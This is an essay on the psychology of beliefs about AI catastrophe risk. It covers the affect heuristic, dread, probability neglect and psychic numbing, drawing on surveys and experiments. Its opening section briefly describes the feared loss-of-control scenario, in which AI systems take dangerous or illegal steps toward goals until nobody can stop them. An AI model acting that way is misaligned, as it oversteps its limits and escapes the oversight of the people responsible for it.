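# Emotional motives behind beliefs about AI risk

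## What it means for an emotion to shape a belief about AI risk

An AI risk belief is a person's estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, together with a view of how bad that catastrophe would be. People who follow the subject often summarize the first part as p(doom), an informal name for the probability someone gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates vary enormously, and each camp has a psychological explanation for the other's view. Worried people say that the unworried can't face the thought of dying, or assume that somebody sensible must be in charge. The unworried reply that the worried are anxious by temperament, or enjoy the idea of living at the most important moment in history. Psychologists can in principle test such claims, but first someone has to specify what the emotion does and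 which part of the belief it affects.

### How far the estimates spread

The feared catastrophe is mostly a loss of control. Companies give AI systems longer tasks and more independence, the systems sometimes take dangerous or illegal steps to reach a goal, and at some level of capability nobody can stop them. The Los Angeles Times described this worry in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher,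 now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Many people in the field doubt that AI could trigger an apocalypse. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, or it starts to resemble a religious one. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubted the popular scenario of an AI-made plague because building a pathogen takes a long series of delicate physical steps, and one mistake ruins the result.

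A reader could weigh the arguments about AI risk without any psychology, but people still disagree widely after hearing them, and that disagreement invites psychological explanations. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, released in September 2026, presents the latest survey by the research project AI Impacts of people who publish at the top AI venues, conducted in December 2024. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 1,489 researchers gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% for the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted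 replied, and their answers are now almost two years old.

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because people answer different questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made between May 19 and June 10, 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. For the period to 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. The assumed speed of progress can therefore multiply an estimate by five or about twelve without any change in emotion. AI Impacts also asked about a different outcome. A future in which everyone survives but machines permanently run everything would count as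 a disaster in its survey but not in the panel's.

The public's beliefs are harder to judge, because someone who tells a pollster that there is a "moderate risk" of AI destroying humanity may not have anything like a probability in mind. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, a result that SmarterArticles discusses in *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First polled more than two thousand people in each of six Western countries for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none, Irtafax reported in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). On average, 12% called destruction almost certain. The poll took place within a week of Coxon's resignation, so concern may have been temporarily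 high. Yet members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 35% chance of a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%. The panel and the polls sampled different people, so the comparison is loose.

Pew Research Center has a longer series that measures feeling. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life: 37% in 2021, then 38%, 52%, 51%, 50%, and 52% in June 2026. Over the same years, the share who feel more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the national figure has barely changed since. Among adults under 30, however, concern kept rising, from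 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. The latest survey covers 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2021 question used somewhat different wording, as Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes.

The Pew question doesn't mention catastrophe. A person can feel more concerned than excited about AI because they expect it to reduce the number of jobs, as 71% of the same respondents do, and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Therapists told CBS News that more of their clients feel anxious about AI, and they also pointed to the job market (*How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?*, 2026). So people's general feelings toward AI are weak evidence of why some believe it will cause human extinction.

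### Four things "emotional" can mean

Dana, an invented reader, is a bookkeeper at a primary school. One morning in September, she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% if asked. At lunch she reads Hubinger's warning, and by evening she puts the chance at 15%. A friend tells her she is being emotional. He could mean several things, which deserve different answers.

Perhaps Dana used a feeling as information. Her stomach dropped when she read the post, and she took that as a sign of how dangerous AI is. Psychologists call this quick sense that something is good or bad "affect." Here the feeling is a reaction to AI itself, and Dana uses it in place of a calculation she doesn't know how to do. That isn't obviously foolish, since gut feelings are right about many things. But her stomach would probably have dropped about as much if Hubinger had written 3%, and to that extent the feeling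 is a poor way to tell 3% from 10%.

A mood could also have affected her judgment. Dana had slept badly and quarrelled with her landlord before work, and on a day like that everything seems more likely to go wrong. She worries more about the school budget and her knee, and human extinction seems more likely too. Her gloom has nothing to do with AI, so she would probably discount it if she noticed where it came from. Noticing that a warning about AI had frightened her would not give her the same reason to discount her fear.

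The friend may instead suspect that Dana wants the conclusion to be true. She might want something the belief would give her, such as a reason to stop caring about the budget or the pleasure of having been right about her brother-in-law's AI start-up, even if she doesn't want extinction itself. The same kind of wish can just as easily favor the opposite conclusion. If Dana had a new baby, she might look for reassurance, find Xing's point about pathogens, and close the browser before reading any reply. In both cases, the sign is uneven scrutiny, where she readily accepts the arguments she likes and questions the rest closely. Strictly speaking, this is the only one of the four senses that involves an emotional motive, meaning a wish to feel something, or to avoid feeling it, that pushes a belief one way whatever the evidence.

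The last possibility is that the fear came after the belief. Dana spent the afternoon reading arguments on both sides, settled on 15%, and then lay awake. Her fear played no part in the estimate, though to her friend she looks exactly like someone carried away by fear. If a sedative took the fear away, her estimate would stay at 15%, whereas we would expect it to change if she had based it on how afraid she felt.

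These stories can mix in real people. When Dana lies awake, she goes back to her phone and reads more warnings, so a feeling that began as a consequence of her belief starts to affect which evidence she sees. In a fifth story, emotion plays no causal role. A specialist told Dana, a layperson, that he puts the risk above 10%, and she moved toward his number because specialists sometimes know things laypeople don't. Anyone who wants to explain Dana's 15% by her emotions has to show that they affected her estimate beyond the effect of what the specialist told her.

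### Probability, badness, and the willingness to think about it

An emotion can change how likely Dana thinks a catastrophe is or how terrible she thinks it would be, and other people can't easily tell which has changed. Suppose her concern is proportional to expected harm, the probability *p* multiplied by the badness *D*. Raising *p* from 5% to 10% doubles her concern, and so does doubling *D*. Her friend sees only that she is twice as concerned. He may give her reasons why loss of control is unlikely, but if a sudden, vivid sense of her daughter never growing up raised *D*, those reasons don't address what changed.

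An emotion can also leave both numbers unchanged but affect whether Dana thinks about the subject or does anything about it. SmarterArticles emphasizes that in the survey where 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of the people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. It looks as though people hold the belief without acting on it, and numbness or avoidance may be part of the reason. But using chatbots doesn't prove that the belief is insincere, since Dana wouldn't measurably lower the risk by writing her own emails. Avoidance may also keep a person from forming any estimate until a pollster asks for one, and then the person makes one up.

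Common survey questions don't measure all of these equally well. YouGov asked about likelihood, using words rather than numbers. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that pollsters have since borrowed, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% can agree wholeheartedly, because a 1% chance of everyone dying still means a large number of expected deaths. Agreement with the statement is therefore weak evidence about a person's *p*.

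Experts seem to argue about probability. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. Across 209 conclusions about existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from a failure. If some hidden motive drives that dispute, it must be affecting their probability estimates. The paper makes no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and it notes that the reasoning people express may not be the reasoning that produced their opinion.

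### Why a correlation between worry and p(doom) settles little

Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.5 between how worried people feel about AI and their p(doom). Worry may inflate the estimate, but much the same correlation could arise in other ways. Let *W* be worry and *P* the estimate, each scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The correlation is 0.5 whether worry drives the estimate (*P* = 0.5*W* + noise) or the estimate drives the worry (*W* = 0.5*P* + noise). If neither affects the other and both depend on a third thing, such as hours spent reading about AI, with a weight of 0.7 on each, the correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A larger sample would estimate the correlation more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right.

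Likewise, if people with a low p(doom) are cheerful, their cheerfulness may have lowered their estimates, or they may be cheerful because they don't expect AI to kill them.

Randomly assigning an emotion can show whether it affects belief. In such an experiment, a random half of the volunteers write about a time when they were badly frightened, and the other half describe their kitchen. Everyone then reads the same warning about AI and gives their p(doom) as a percentage. Because the groups were assigned at random, earlier p(doom) estimates or reading habits could explain a difference between them only by chance. The fright has to come from something other than AI, because a film about rogue machines, for example, would carry arguments as well as fear. Even a clean result would show only that fear can move an estimate by some amount for a while, and Hubinger's 10% might still have nothing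 to do with fear. To test whether belief produces the feeling, researchers could randomly assign the argument and measure worry afterwards.

Researchers could also measure the emotion before the belief exists. They could record trait anxiety, a person's stable tendency to feel anxious, among people who have never encountered the case for AI catastrophe, and check later who found it convincing. The belief couldn't have caused anxiety that came before it. But something else could have shaped both, so this method provides weaker evidence than random assignment. It is also getting hard to find people who haven't encountered the case.

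A recent study shows how much is missing even when researchers measure people twice. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk at which Soares himself argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose by 6 points, and 54 people did not change their estimates. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject before. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them.

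Kestin and Soares asked no question about feelings and had no comparison group, so their data can't show whether the arguments or dread raised the audience's estimates of AI risk. They take respondents' increased confidence as a sign of genuine belief updating, but a frightened person might grow more confident too. They acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates. Asking about worry before and after would have shown whether the people who became more frightened were the ones who raised their estimates. Showing whether the fear or the change in belief came first would have required random assignment.

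### The proposed motives

Some of the proposed emotional causes would lead people to see more risk from AI, and others would lead them to see less. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from research on other subjects, such as illness, charity and older technologies. Showing that an emotion shaped a belief would still leave open whether the belief is true. Debunking arguments address this issue by claiming that a belief deserves less confidence because of what caused it.

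| Proposed cause | Direction it is said to push | Kind of evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Dread of an uncontrollable, fatal hazard | Alarm | Surveys in which people rate many hazards |
| Fear and trait anxiety | Alarm | Experiments that induce an emotion; questionnaires |
| Psychic numbing, when feeling fails to grow with the number of victims | Dismissal, mainly through badness and action | Experiments on donations and the value of lives |
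| Optimism bias | Dismissal | Surveys and experiments, largely on personal misfortunes |
| Dread of death | Either: denial, or devotion to a cause | Experiments that remind people of their own death |
| Information avoidance | Dismissal, or no estimate at all | Laboratory and field studies, many on medical tests |
| Trust in authority | Dismissal | Surveys and some experiments on existing institutions |
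| Hope for cures, long life and abundance | Dismissal, or acceptance of the risk | Experiments on wishful thinking; inference from what enthusiasts say |
| Wish for a meaningful or heroic life | Either: averting the disaster, or building the technology | Research on meaning in life; inference from personal accounts |

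## How feelings enter estimates of probability and harm

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate the odds from, so Dana, whose estimate rose from 1% to 15% in a day, must have based it on something else. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people judge risks they can't calculate.

### One feeling, two answers

The more useful people find a technology, the safer they tend to think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a study of attitudes to AI, notes this pattern in earlier research on technologies from genetically modified food to nuclear energy. In reality, risk and benefit tend to rise together, because societies tolerate dangerous activities only if they are useful.

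Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things, and consult their overall feeling about something to judge both its risk and its benefit. This shortcut is called the affect heuristic. For example, people who like nuclear power would judge its risk to be low and its benefit to be high.

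In one experiment, just over 200 University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then rated each technology again after reading a short text about it. Some students read only about high benefits. Their text on nuclear power described its nearly unlimited supply and its independence from imported oil but didn't mention safety. After reading about the benefits, these students gave lower average risk ratings to all three technologies. Conversely, a text about nuclear power's good safety record raised its judged benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, as well as lowering its judged risk from 7.48 to 6.61.

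Despite these averages, many students didn't behave as predicted. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

Still, the basic finding has held up. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that the benefits were high lowered judged risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. Reading that they were low did not raise judged risk, although the heuristic implies it should. Information about risk had a larger effect, with alarming texts lowering judged benefit by about one point.

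Neither team showed that one rating affected the other through feelings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good." Finucane's team tried to isolate feeling by giving people five seconds to answer, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. Among 54 Australian students who rated 23 hazards, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but, with so few students, only borderline significant.

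A little algebra shows how a feeling can reverse a real relationship. Let *r* and *b* be a hazard's real risk and benefit, and let *A* be how much someone likes it. Suppose the person perceives a risk of *R* = *r* − *kA* and a benefit of *B* = *b* + *kA*, where *k* is the weight of the feeling. If liking is unrelated to the real risk and benefit, then

Cov(*R*, *B*) = Cov(*r*, *b*) − *k*² Var(*A*).

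Suppose real risk (*r*), real benefit (*b*) and feeling (*A*) each have a standard deviation of one, and real risk and benefit correlate at +0.3. When *k*, the weight given to feeling, is 1, perceived risk and benefit correlate at −0.35. When *k* is 0.5, the correlation is about 0.04, because the effect of feeling nearly cancels the real correlation.

The weight *k* should be larger when people know less. *The Affect Heuristic* describes work in which Yoav Ganzach found something like this among financial analysts. For familiar stocks, the analysts' ratings of risk and return rose together, as economic theory predicts, but they judged unfamiliar stocks as generally good or bad. For most people, advanced AI is closer to an unfamiliar stock.

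But when many people judge a single technology, an inverse correlation between perceived risks and benefits can also come from what they have read. Someone who learns about AI from company announcements hears about large benefits and small risks, and someone who follows its critics hears the reverse. Both could be reasoning without emotion from one-sided evidence.

### Dread now and regret later

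*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes two ways emotion enters a decision. An anticipated emotion is one a person expects to feel later. If Dana imagines how bitterly she would regret having ignored a warning, she can weigh that regret by how likely it is, as she would any other consequence. The knot in her stomach as she reads the warning is an anticipatory emotion, which she feels now whether or not the disaster ever comes.

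Standard theories of choice have room for predicted regret but mostly ignore the fear people feel while deciding. That fear grows when the outcome is vivid or close in time, but it hardly responds to probability. It can therefore conflict with a person's calculation of the risk, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that the feeling then often controls what the person does. People with phobias, for example, usually know that there is little to fear, but they are afraid anyway. In one experiment they discuss, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from "all possible causes." The second policy also covers terrorism, but its description is less vivid.

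Feelings can change people's estimates of risk as well as their behavior, though someone can behave fearfully without raising their estimate. People who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for floods, disease and other causes of death than people who had read happy ones. Not every unpleasant emotion raises estimates, and fear and anger can have opposite effects.

Fear can carry some information about risk. In a well-known card game, some decks offer large wins but occasional ruinous losses. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before drawing from those decks. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex don't, and they keep drawing from them until they go broke, even though they understand the game. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the risky decks were designed to be bad bets, and that the fearless patients would have won if those decks had paid better on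 average. The healthy players had also learned their fear by losing money repeatedly, and nobody can learn to fear extinction that way.

Vividness can distort beliefs about AI in both directions. A robot army is easy to picture, so a film fan may fear it more than the evidence supports. A slow loss of control over software is hard to picture, so people may fear it too little, much as they neglect to buy flood insurance even when the government subsidizes it heavily.

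### Seven dollars to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, studied how emotion changes people's response to probability. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of losing $20, or some chance of a brief but painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report the amounts:

| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
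|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock grew 99-fold, but the payment grew by less than 50%. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents. This is probability neglect, in which people who feel strongly about an outcome react to the possibility of it and largely ignore the odds.

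The same pattern appeared when both outcomes had a dollar value. Students responded less to the odds of winning a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Paris and Rome than to the odds of winning $500 off their tuition. This weighs against the objection that the pattern arises because people can multiply a $20 loss by its probability but have to guess at the value of a shock. *A shocking experiment* later used real painful shocks and found that people distorted the probabilities of those too, though this doesn't show that they distort them more for shocks than for money.

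Physiological measurements support the same conclusion. In several older experiments, volunteers waited through a countdown for a shock of known strength and probability. Their heart rates rose more when the possible shock was stronger, but its probability made no difference unless it was zero.

If fear of AI works like this, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may feel about as frightened as someone who puts it at 10%, while someone who thinks it impossible feels no fear. This doesn't mean fear raised anyone's estimate, since the experimenters had told the volunteers the odds. Fear becomes a problem when someone like Dana, who has no known odds to go by, estimates them from how afraid she feels. Feelings also respond poorly to the number of deaths, a separate failure known as scope insensitivity.

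### Dread and the unknown

Risk researchers use "dread" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* lists them: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it, whether the people exposed to it understand it, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how severe the consequences are, and whether people have grown used to the risk or dread it.

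Many of these ratings overlap, since people who call a hazard uncontrollable also tend to call it catastrophic. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with a few composite scores that account for most of the correlations among them. Researchers have repeatedly found a dread factor, which combines lack of control, catastrophic potential and the feeling of dread, and an unknown factor, which combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. A third factor, the number of people exposed, gets less attention. Researchers can then map each hazard, with its dread score on one axis and its unknown score on the other.

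The traits usually grouped under dread don't cluster the same way for every hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analyzed American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the dread response grouped together, but for two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate factor. This matters for AI because worries about it center on loss of control.

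The scenario that frightens Hubinger closely matches the definition of dread, and it is also new and poorly understood, so it should fall in the corner of the map where both scores are high. This is an inference from the definitions, and ratings of "artificial intelligence" as a whole are a poor test of it. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* includes AI among 1,004 sources of risk that people rated on nine such scales, but someone rating "artificial intelligence" may be thinking of a chatbot, a driverless car or the end of the world.

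A high dread score also doesn't imply a high probability. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* links dread to the importance of the consequences and gives nuclear war as an example of something people dread intensely but consider unlikely. Dread may therefore raise *D*, the badness, more than it raises *p*.

### What people feel about a singularity

In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 American adults about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. They asked participants about their fear of the singularity, their general feelings toward it, the consequences they expected, and their attitude to AI.

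People with warmer feelings about the singularity tended to have more favorable attitudes to AI (a correlation of 0.57) and less fear (−0.30). Expectations of good and bad consequences were inversely related here too, with a correlation of −0.38.

Fear and general feeling overlap heavily, with a correlation of −0.58, and it is worth asking what fear adds once we know the general feeling. Treating the published figures as ordinary correlations, the standardized weight of fear is

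(−0.30 + 0.57 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.05,

which is practically nothing. Among people who feel equally good or bad about the singularity, the frightened ones are no more hostile to AI. This fits the idea that one overall feeling does most of the work. In the more elaborate statistical model that Coelho and colleagues fitted, fear even had a positive total effect of 0.32 on attitudes. It would be rash to conclude from this that fear makes people like AI. When two predictors overlap this much, the sign of the weaker one can flip, and the model fitted the data only moderately well by one common measure.

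The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One fear item measures concern that AI will become uncontrollable, which is nearly a belief about AI risk. One attitude item is a scale from "dangerous" to "safe." Part of each correlation may therefore come from measuring the same opinion twice. The survey took place at a single time, so it doesn't establish the direction of cause, and respondents didn't estimate the probability of extinction.

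### Enthusiasts, critics and people who expect both

An enthusiast thinking about AI might remember the evening it helped her diagnose her son's rash, while a critic might remember the illustrators he knows who lost work. If each judges the risk by how that memory feels, her estimate will be low and his will be high. Both are using the affect heuristic, so if that is a reason to distrust his estimate, it is equally a reason to distrust hers.

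Some people don't fit this account. A critic may dislike AI because he thinks companies exaggerate what it can do. He will probably dismiss talk of extinction as more exaggeration, so his p(doom) will be close to zero despite his dislike. Other people expect AI either to cure most diseases or to kill everyone, and a single good or bad feeling can't easily produce both expectations.

A belief about AI's capability can make perceived risk and perceived benefit rise together. If *C*, how powerful someone expects AI to become, replaces both *r* and *b* in the earlier equations, the covariance between perceived risk and perceived benefit becomes Var(*C*) − *k*² Var(*A*). This is positive if people differ mainly in how powerful they expect AI to become, and negative if they differ mainly in how much they like it. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied disagreed largely over forecasts,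 so risk and benefit estimates may well rise together among specialists even if they move in opposite directions among the public.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people a text that describes only AI's benefits, such as new drugs designed in weeks, and then asking for their p(doom). Readers who rely on affect should lower their estimates, while those who reason from capability might raise them, because a system that can design drugs in weeks can probably do dangerous things as well. Few people think a more effective preservative is more dangerous, so the experiments on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives can't settle this.

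Emotion may still influence someone who expects both great benefit and great danger from AI. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear of bad outcomes and hope for good ones lead people to give too much weight to small probabilities. A person who vividly imagines both paradise and extinction could therefore overweight the probability of each, even without wishful thinking.

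## Why larger numbers of deaths do not feel proportionally worse

If Dana's concern were proportional to expected harm, she would care a thousand times as much about a catastrophe that killed eight billion people as about an equally likely one that killed eight million. Hardly anyone's concern grows that way, which may be part of why people can believe in a risk of extinction and still treat it as one problem among many. Psychologists have several names for this failure and often use them interchangeably, although some of the effects they name are much better supported than others.

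### Numbing, insensitivity and fade

In 1962, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him that, surrounded by the dead and dying, they had stopped feeling anything, though they understood what they were seeing. Lifton called this psychic numbing, a defense against feelings they could not have borne. He later applied the term to people living under the threat of nuclear war.

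The psychologist Paul Slovic extended the idea from survivors to onlookers. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he used it to explain why the world repeatedly fails to stop genocide, and called for legal and institutional mechanisms to enforce a proper response. In Slovic's sense, people reading about a distant massacre are numb because their feeling does not grow with the number of victims, or even shrinks, rather than because they are defending against trauma.

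Scope insensitivity concerns what people would give up to prevent a harm, regardless of how they feel about it. In the standard example, a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Compassion fade is a stronger claim, that both feeling and help decline as the victims multiply.

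A person can be numb without being insensitive to scope, or insensitive to scope without being numb. Someone may feel no worse about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, but offer far more money for the larger number because she multiplies by the number of birds. Another person may feel much worse about the larger number but offer $80 for either, because that is all he can spare for birds.

Let *V*(*n*) be how much it matters to someone to save *n* lives. If every life counts equally, *V*(*n*) = *n*, a straight line. If sensitivity diminishes, the line flattens, which is often modeled as *V*(*n*) = *n*^β, with β between zero and one. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Dyer and Kolic, 2020) cites earlier work that fitted a β of 0.32 to people's sensitivity to war deaths. With that exponent, a thousandfold increase in deaths seems only about nine times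 as bad. The bird survey implies a β of roughly 0.02, since a hundredfold increase in birds raised payments by a tenth. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) proposed a curve that flattens and then turns down, so that beyond some point additional victims reduce *V*(*n*). The last column of the table shows donations from one of that paper's experiments, divided by the amount for a single child.

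| Number of victims | Proportional | Flattening (β = 0.32) | Declining (donations in Västfjäll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.95 | 0.86 |

Dyer and Kolic looked for numbing outside the laboratory, in about 19 million tweets about COVID-19 posted in 12 countries between March and June 2020. As daily cases and deaths rose, users wrote more about death but with fewer emotional words. Numbing would look like this, but so would getting used to the news. Emotional language peaked in mid-to-late March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and many countries introduced restrictions, and it would probably have fallen afterwards even if the death toll had stayed flat.

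Slovic's group also studied what happens when the number of lives saved stays fixed and the number at risk grows. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people judged an intervention more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) give the example of preferring to save 4,500 people out of 11,000 over 4,500 out of 250,000. They tried to replicate the work and got mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, lists three failed replications of the first original study, all showing the opposite tendency.

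### One child, two children, eight

Västfjäll and colleagues argue that compassion can start to fade with the second victim. They showed 208 Swedish students a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, or of Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or of both. Students who saw one child said they would give 37.7 kronor on average, while those who saw both said they would give 26.3 kronor to the pair. When another 168 students could give away money they had just earned, they gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. This smaller gap is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that two children attract more money than one.

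In another experiment, the team recorded the activity of a cheek muscle used in smiling while 107 students looked at one, two or eight children. The muscle was most active for a single child and much less active for two. Donations also fell, but only from 24.9 kronor for one child to 21.3 for eight. In a further study, the researchers presented eight children as one family, and students offered about as much for the family (32.1 kronor) as for a single child (31.8). They offered 20.0 kronor for eight unrelated children.

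Naming a possible victim also affected a choice about deaths. The team asked 559 Oregon students to choose between two plans for dealing with a leaking chemical train. One plan would kill either 40 or 60 people, with equal probability. The other had an even chance of killing 150 people or none, and about half the students chose it. When the better outcome of this riskier plan was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, only 34% chose it, although the expected number of deaths rose from 75 to just 75.5. With three named engineers, 40% chose it, but the difference between 34% and 40% could easily be chance.

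These experiments also bear on whether numbness is an emotional motive. Some psychologists think people faced with many victims expect to be overwhelmed and turn their attention away to protect themselves. That would be a motive in the strict sense, because it involves a wish to avoid a feeling. Västfjäll and colleagues think their data support a different explanation. The pleasant feelings that go with helping declined as the number of children grew, and they predicted donations, while negative feelings did neither. If they are right, numbness is mostly a limit on what people can feel, and it would be a mistake to accuse a numb onlooker of not wanting to face the truth.

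### What larger samples found

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is the best-known demonstration that one victim moves people more than many. People gave more to one identified child than to a cause described with statistics. But Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the two appeals differed in several other ways. The child's appeal included a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points with no picture, and it covered adults as well as children.

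Hart and colleagues removed these differences by giving 1,085 Americans nearly identical texts about hunger in Kenya, one about a girl named Rokia and the other about girls across the country. They separately varied whether a picture appeared. The number of victims had no detectable effect on feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid. In another experiment, with 924 people, it didn't matter whether an appeal described one poor mother, five, or millions. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not copy the original procedure exactly. Their participants pledged money they might win in a lottery, and the samples were too small to detect the tiny effect (a correlation of about 0.05) that an earlier literature review had found.

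Even that tiny effect may not exist. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) ran a preregistered replication of the study by Small and colleagues, fixing their plan before collecting data, and found no advantage for the identified child. When they reanalyzed the experiments in the earlier review and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimated correlation dropped to 0.002.

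Neither team repeated Västfjäll and colleagues' comparison of one child with two, so compassion fade may still occur under some conditions. The more recent *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports compassion fade in one of its experiments. It also reports that identifying a victim mostly affected people's emotions and not their willingness to donate. But we shouldn't explain public attitudes to AI by assuming that a billion deaths move people less than one.

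Scope insensitivity has held up best, and even the failed replications support it. Participants in Hart and colleagues' experiments pledged about as much for millions of people as for one, and reported about the same strength of feeling. That can be reasonable, because ten dollars buys the same amount of food however many others are hungry. The responses to the bird survey are harder to justify, because people were paying for the number of birds saved.

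Still, each group in the bird survey saw only one number, and 20,000 birds is hard to judge without something to compare it with. People respond much more to scale when they see two numbers. Data Colada, a blog on the reliability of behavioral research, describes work by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in which separate groups offered almost the same amount for one needy child as for twenty. People who were asked first about one child and then about twenty offered more for the twenty. *Victim identifiability* found in several experiments that asking about one child first increased what people would give to a group. So people can partly correct their insensitivity when something draws their attention to the size of the harm.

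### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was far bigger, because only extinction would prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

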